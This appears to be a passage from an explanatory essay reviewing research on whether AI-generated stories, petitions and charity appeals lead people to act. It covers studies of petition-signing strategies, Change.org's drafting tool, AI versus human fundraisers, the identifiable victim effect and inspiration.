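| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to an explicit pledge | 20.6 |
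| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Impact information | Show what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Issue information | Supply facts and expert findings about the issue | 16.2 |

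None of these strategies is storytelling. Emotional activation is the nearest, since it involves asking the person to see the problem through someone else's eyes. A model using it for the ferry might describe a sick man waiting on the quay, but it would not need to say what happened to him next. Its effect ranked between those of issue information and commitment escalation. Given the overall average of 19.7 pp, the four strategies in that range averaged about 19 pp. Emotional activation therefore beat issue information by at most 4.4 pp, and perhaps by much less.

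The main evidence against storytelling, that the storytelling prompt changed opinions less than the prompt that called for facts, does not carry over to action. Facts about the issue were the least effective of the eight approaches at getting people to sign. Similarly, a meta-analysis of statistical and narrative evidence found that stories were better than statistics at changing what people intend to do.

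But a better technique could not have added much. The best strategy beat the worst by 7.5 pp, and with groups of this size a gap of less than about 4 pp between two strategies could easily be due to chance. Even the worst strategy produced more than four fifths of the average effect. Most of the effect probably came from something the strategies had in common, perhaps just a polite and attentive partner spending several minutes on the petition and encouraging the person to sign. A storytelling prompt would have included that too, so its effect would probably have been in the same range.

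The best-known advantage of a story is that absorbed readers may raise fewer objections. This advantage is also less useful for mobilising supporters, who have few objections anyway. A story would have to move them to act in another way, for example by making the closure feel urgent or by showing someone like them doing something about it.

Facts can also move people to act. In the contest with professional canvassers, the model raised far more for Save the Children by explaining what a donation would achieve. A supporter who already knows why the ferry matters may still want to know whether one more signature makes any difference.

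### Better-written petitions that gained no more signatures

The petition website Change.org provides a test outside a paid study. In 2023 it added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. Writers in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access ten weeks before writers in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compared how petitions changed in those three countries with how they changed in Australia over the same weeks. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced all four countries equally.

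Access to the tool added about 55 words to a typical petition of 110, and made the vocabulary more varied and the sentences more complex. In a sample of petitions, raters scored those produced with access as better written (by 0.96 SD) and more persuasive (by 0.86 SD). But the share of petitions that reached ten signatures fell by 4.65 percentage points (confidence interval 1.55 to 7.74), and the share that received a comment within 30 days did not change significantly.

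A large improvement in how persuasive petitions seemed brought no improvement in what people did. Access to the writing tool also made petitions more alike, which may be one reason. Another may be that careful writing used to be a sign of a committed organiser. The quality of the writing predicted a petition's success before the tool arrived, but afterwards the link was weak or even negative. A draft generated from one line about a ferry is also unlikely to include personal details that the petitioner left out, such as the night their mother needed it.

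The study has limits. Corpus and colleagues measured access to the tool rather than use of it, and they estimate that people with access used it for a little over half of their petitions. The model behind the tool is now old. A petition's first ten signatures may also depend more on how many friends its author asks than on the text.

PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online but doesn’t always inspire people to sign* describes research in which outrage helped petitions spread on social media but did not reliably lead people to sign them. This is a reason for caution about emotional stories, because people often judge their success by how widely they are shared, and sharing may not lead to action.

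### Stories told by AI fundraisers

The most direct evidence on stories, AI and action comes from charity appeals. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Fundraisers* (2025), by Thomas Talhelm of the University of Chicago and colleagues at Renmin University, reports three experiments on who tells a story and in what voice. In one, 345 people read an appeal for a fictional girl with a serious illness. The appeal spoke either as the person in need ("I") or about her ("she"), and the researchers presented it as coming from either a human or an AI fundraiser. Each participant had 100 tokens, later exchanged for real money, to keep or give away. Chicago Booth's *Who’s asking?* reports the average gifts:

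| Fundraiser | First-person story | Third-person story |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 69.8 tokens | 44.8 tokens |
| Human | 50.2 tokens | 74.7 tokens |

Talhelm had expected the opposite, because an AI that says "I need help" sounds odd. In a second experiment, with 355 people and a story about a bereaved student, sympathy for the person in need explained the pattern, but the fundraiser's credibility did not. Participants also suspected human fundraisers of manipulation more than AI ones, even when the appeal was identical. Talhelm suggests that a first-person story from an AI combines the closeness of one person's account with a machine's apparent lack of self-interest.

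These results don't fit neatly with the research on AI labels, which found that readers were less absorbed in a story when they believed an AI had written it. Here everyone knew when the appeal came from an AI, and the first-person version still did nearly as well as the best human one, while AI messages designed to pass as human did worse.

The effect is unusually large, which is a reason to wait for a replication. The gap of 25 tokens between the two AI appeals is about one SD. Saeri, Slattery and colleagues (2022) pooled 21 systematic reviews of ways to increase donations, covering 1,339 studies, and found an average effect of *r* = 0.08, or about 0.16 SD. For the result to hold, changing "she" to "I" would have to be about six times as effective as the typical fundraising technique.

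The experiments also cannot show whether a story raises more money than a plain statement of what the donations would buy, because every participant read a story. They varied the narrator's identity and voice, but not how well the story was told.

### One victim or many

A story usually follows one or two people, and charities have long believed that donors give more to one named child than to thousands of unnamed ones. A third experiment on AI fundraisers tested an appeal for disaster relief with 663 people. When the appeal described an anonymous group, narrator and voice made no difference. If stories raise money because they focus on a single person, any model could use the technique, since it takes no skill with plot.

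The belief rests partly on an experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, described in *Compassion Fade*. They asked people to contribute to life-saving treatment for either one sick child or eight, with the same total needed either way. People tended to report more distress and compassion for a single identified child than for a group.

Later evidence is much weaker. *The identifiable victim effect* (2016), a meta-analysis of 41 studies, found an average effect of *r* = 0.05, or about 0.1 SD. The effect was reliable mainly under certain conditions, such as when an appeal for money included a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for the problem. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 2,003 Americans. According to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*,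 an entry in a database of replications, they found no difference in willingness to contribute between a single identified victim and a single unidentified one. Another entry, FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, lists a failed replication of a well-known 2007 study of the same effect, with an estimated effect of zero.

In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024) report five studies with 7,996 participants. Identifying the victim changed how people felt but not how much they gave. Asking people to rate their feelings before they decided, instead of afterwards, did increase donations. A moving story may therefore not lead people to act unless something connects their feelings to the decision.

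Focusing on one person can even work against a political cause. *The elusive power of the individual victim* found no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many, and cites earlier studies in which stories about individuals produced less support for a policy than statistics did. A reader moved by Ines's crossing might pay for a new engine without thinking about the county's decision.

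An appeal with a name and a photograph is hardly a story, though. Most of this research tests whether donors can picture a particular person, not whether they want to know what happens to her. It gives little reason to expect much from adding a sympathetic character to a request for money, but it doesn't show what a developed plot might do.

### Inspiration

Feeling sorry for someone differs from feeling inspired. In 2003 the psychologists Todd Thrash and Andrew Elliot described inspiration as having three parts: something prompts the feeling, rather than the person simply deciding to have it; the person becomes aware of a better possibility; and they want to bring it about. Their questionnaire measures how often and how strongly people feel inspired, including how often they feel inspired to do something. *Cross-cultural Inspiration Detection and Analysis* (2024) summarises research finding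 that people who are often inspired tend to be more intrinsically motivated and less competitive.

By this definition, a signature is not evidence of inspiration. Someone may sign because a chatbot helped them make a plan, or because refusing after a friendly conversation felt awkward. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about seven mechanisms, including emotion, regret and commitment, but not about inspiration.

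Research on inspiring text by models has mostly studied the text rather than its effect on readers. *Cross-cultural Inspiration Detection and Analysis* collected inspiring posts from India and Britain, along with AI-generated ones, to compare how they were written. *The Anatomy of Speech Persuasion* (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite short talks by French doctoral students to make them more or less persuasive. The model repeatedly made the same kinds of stylistic changes, including changes to the emotional vocabulary, instead of adapting each talk as a human speaker might. The study compared the wording of the talks, so it does not show whether an audience would have found the rewritten ones more stirring.

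PsyPost's *Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech* reports an experiment in which readers found AI-written answers more authentic than politicians' real ones, even though the model used more abstract nouns. This is possibly in part because the real answers came from live speech, which often reads badly on the page. An answer can also seem authentic without moving anyone to act.

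Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle whether models can inspire people to act. In it, a model would write a speech, a sermon or a motivational story, and researchers would record both how inspired the audience felt and what it did afterwards. For now, any claim either way is a guess based on related evidence, most of it about petitions and small donations.

Researchers running such an experiment would also have to choose who delivers the words. The University of Melbourne's *Don't let AI give your eulogy* points out that people are poor at spotting AI-written text in blind tests, but that a eulogy is not a blind test, because the mourners are listening for someone they know. A congregation also knows its preacher, and a crowd at a rally may know what the speaker has risked for the cause. A model can write "I was on the boat that night", but whether those words move anyone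 to act may depend on whether the speaker was there.
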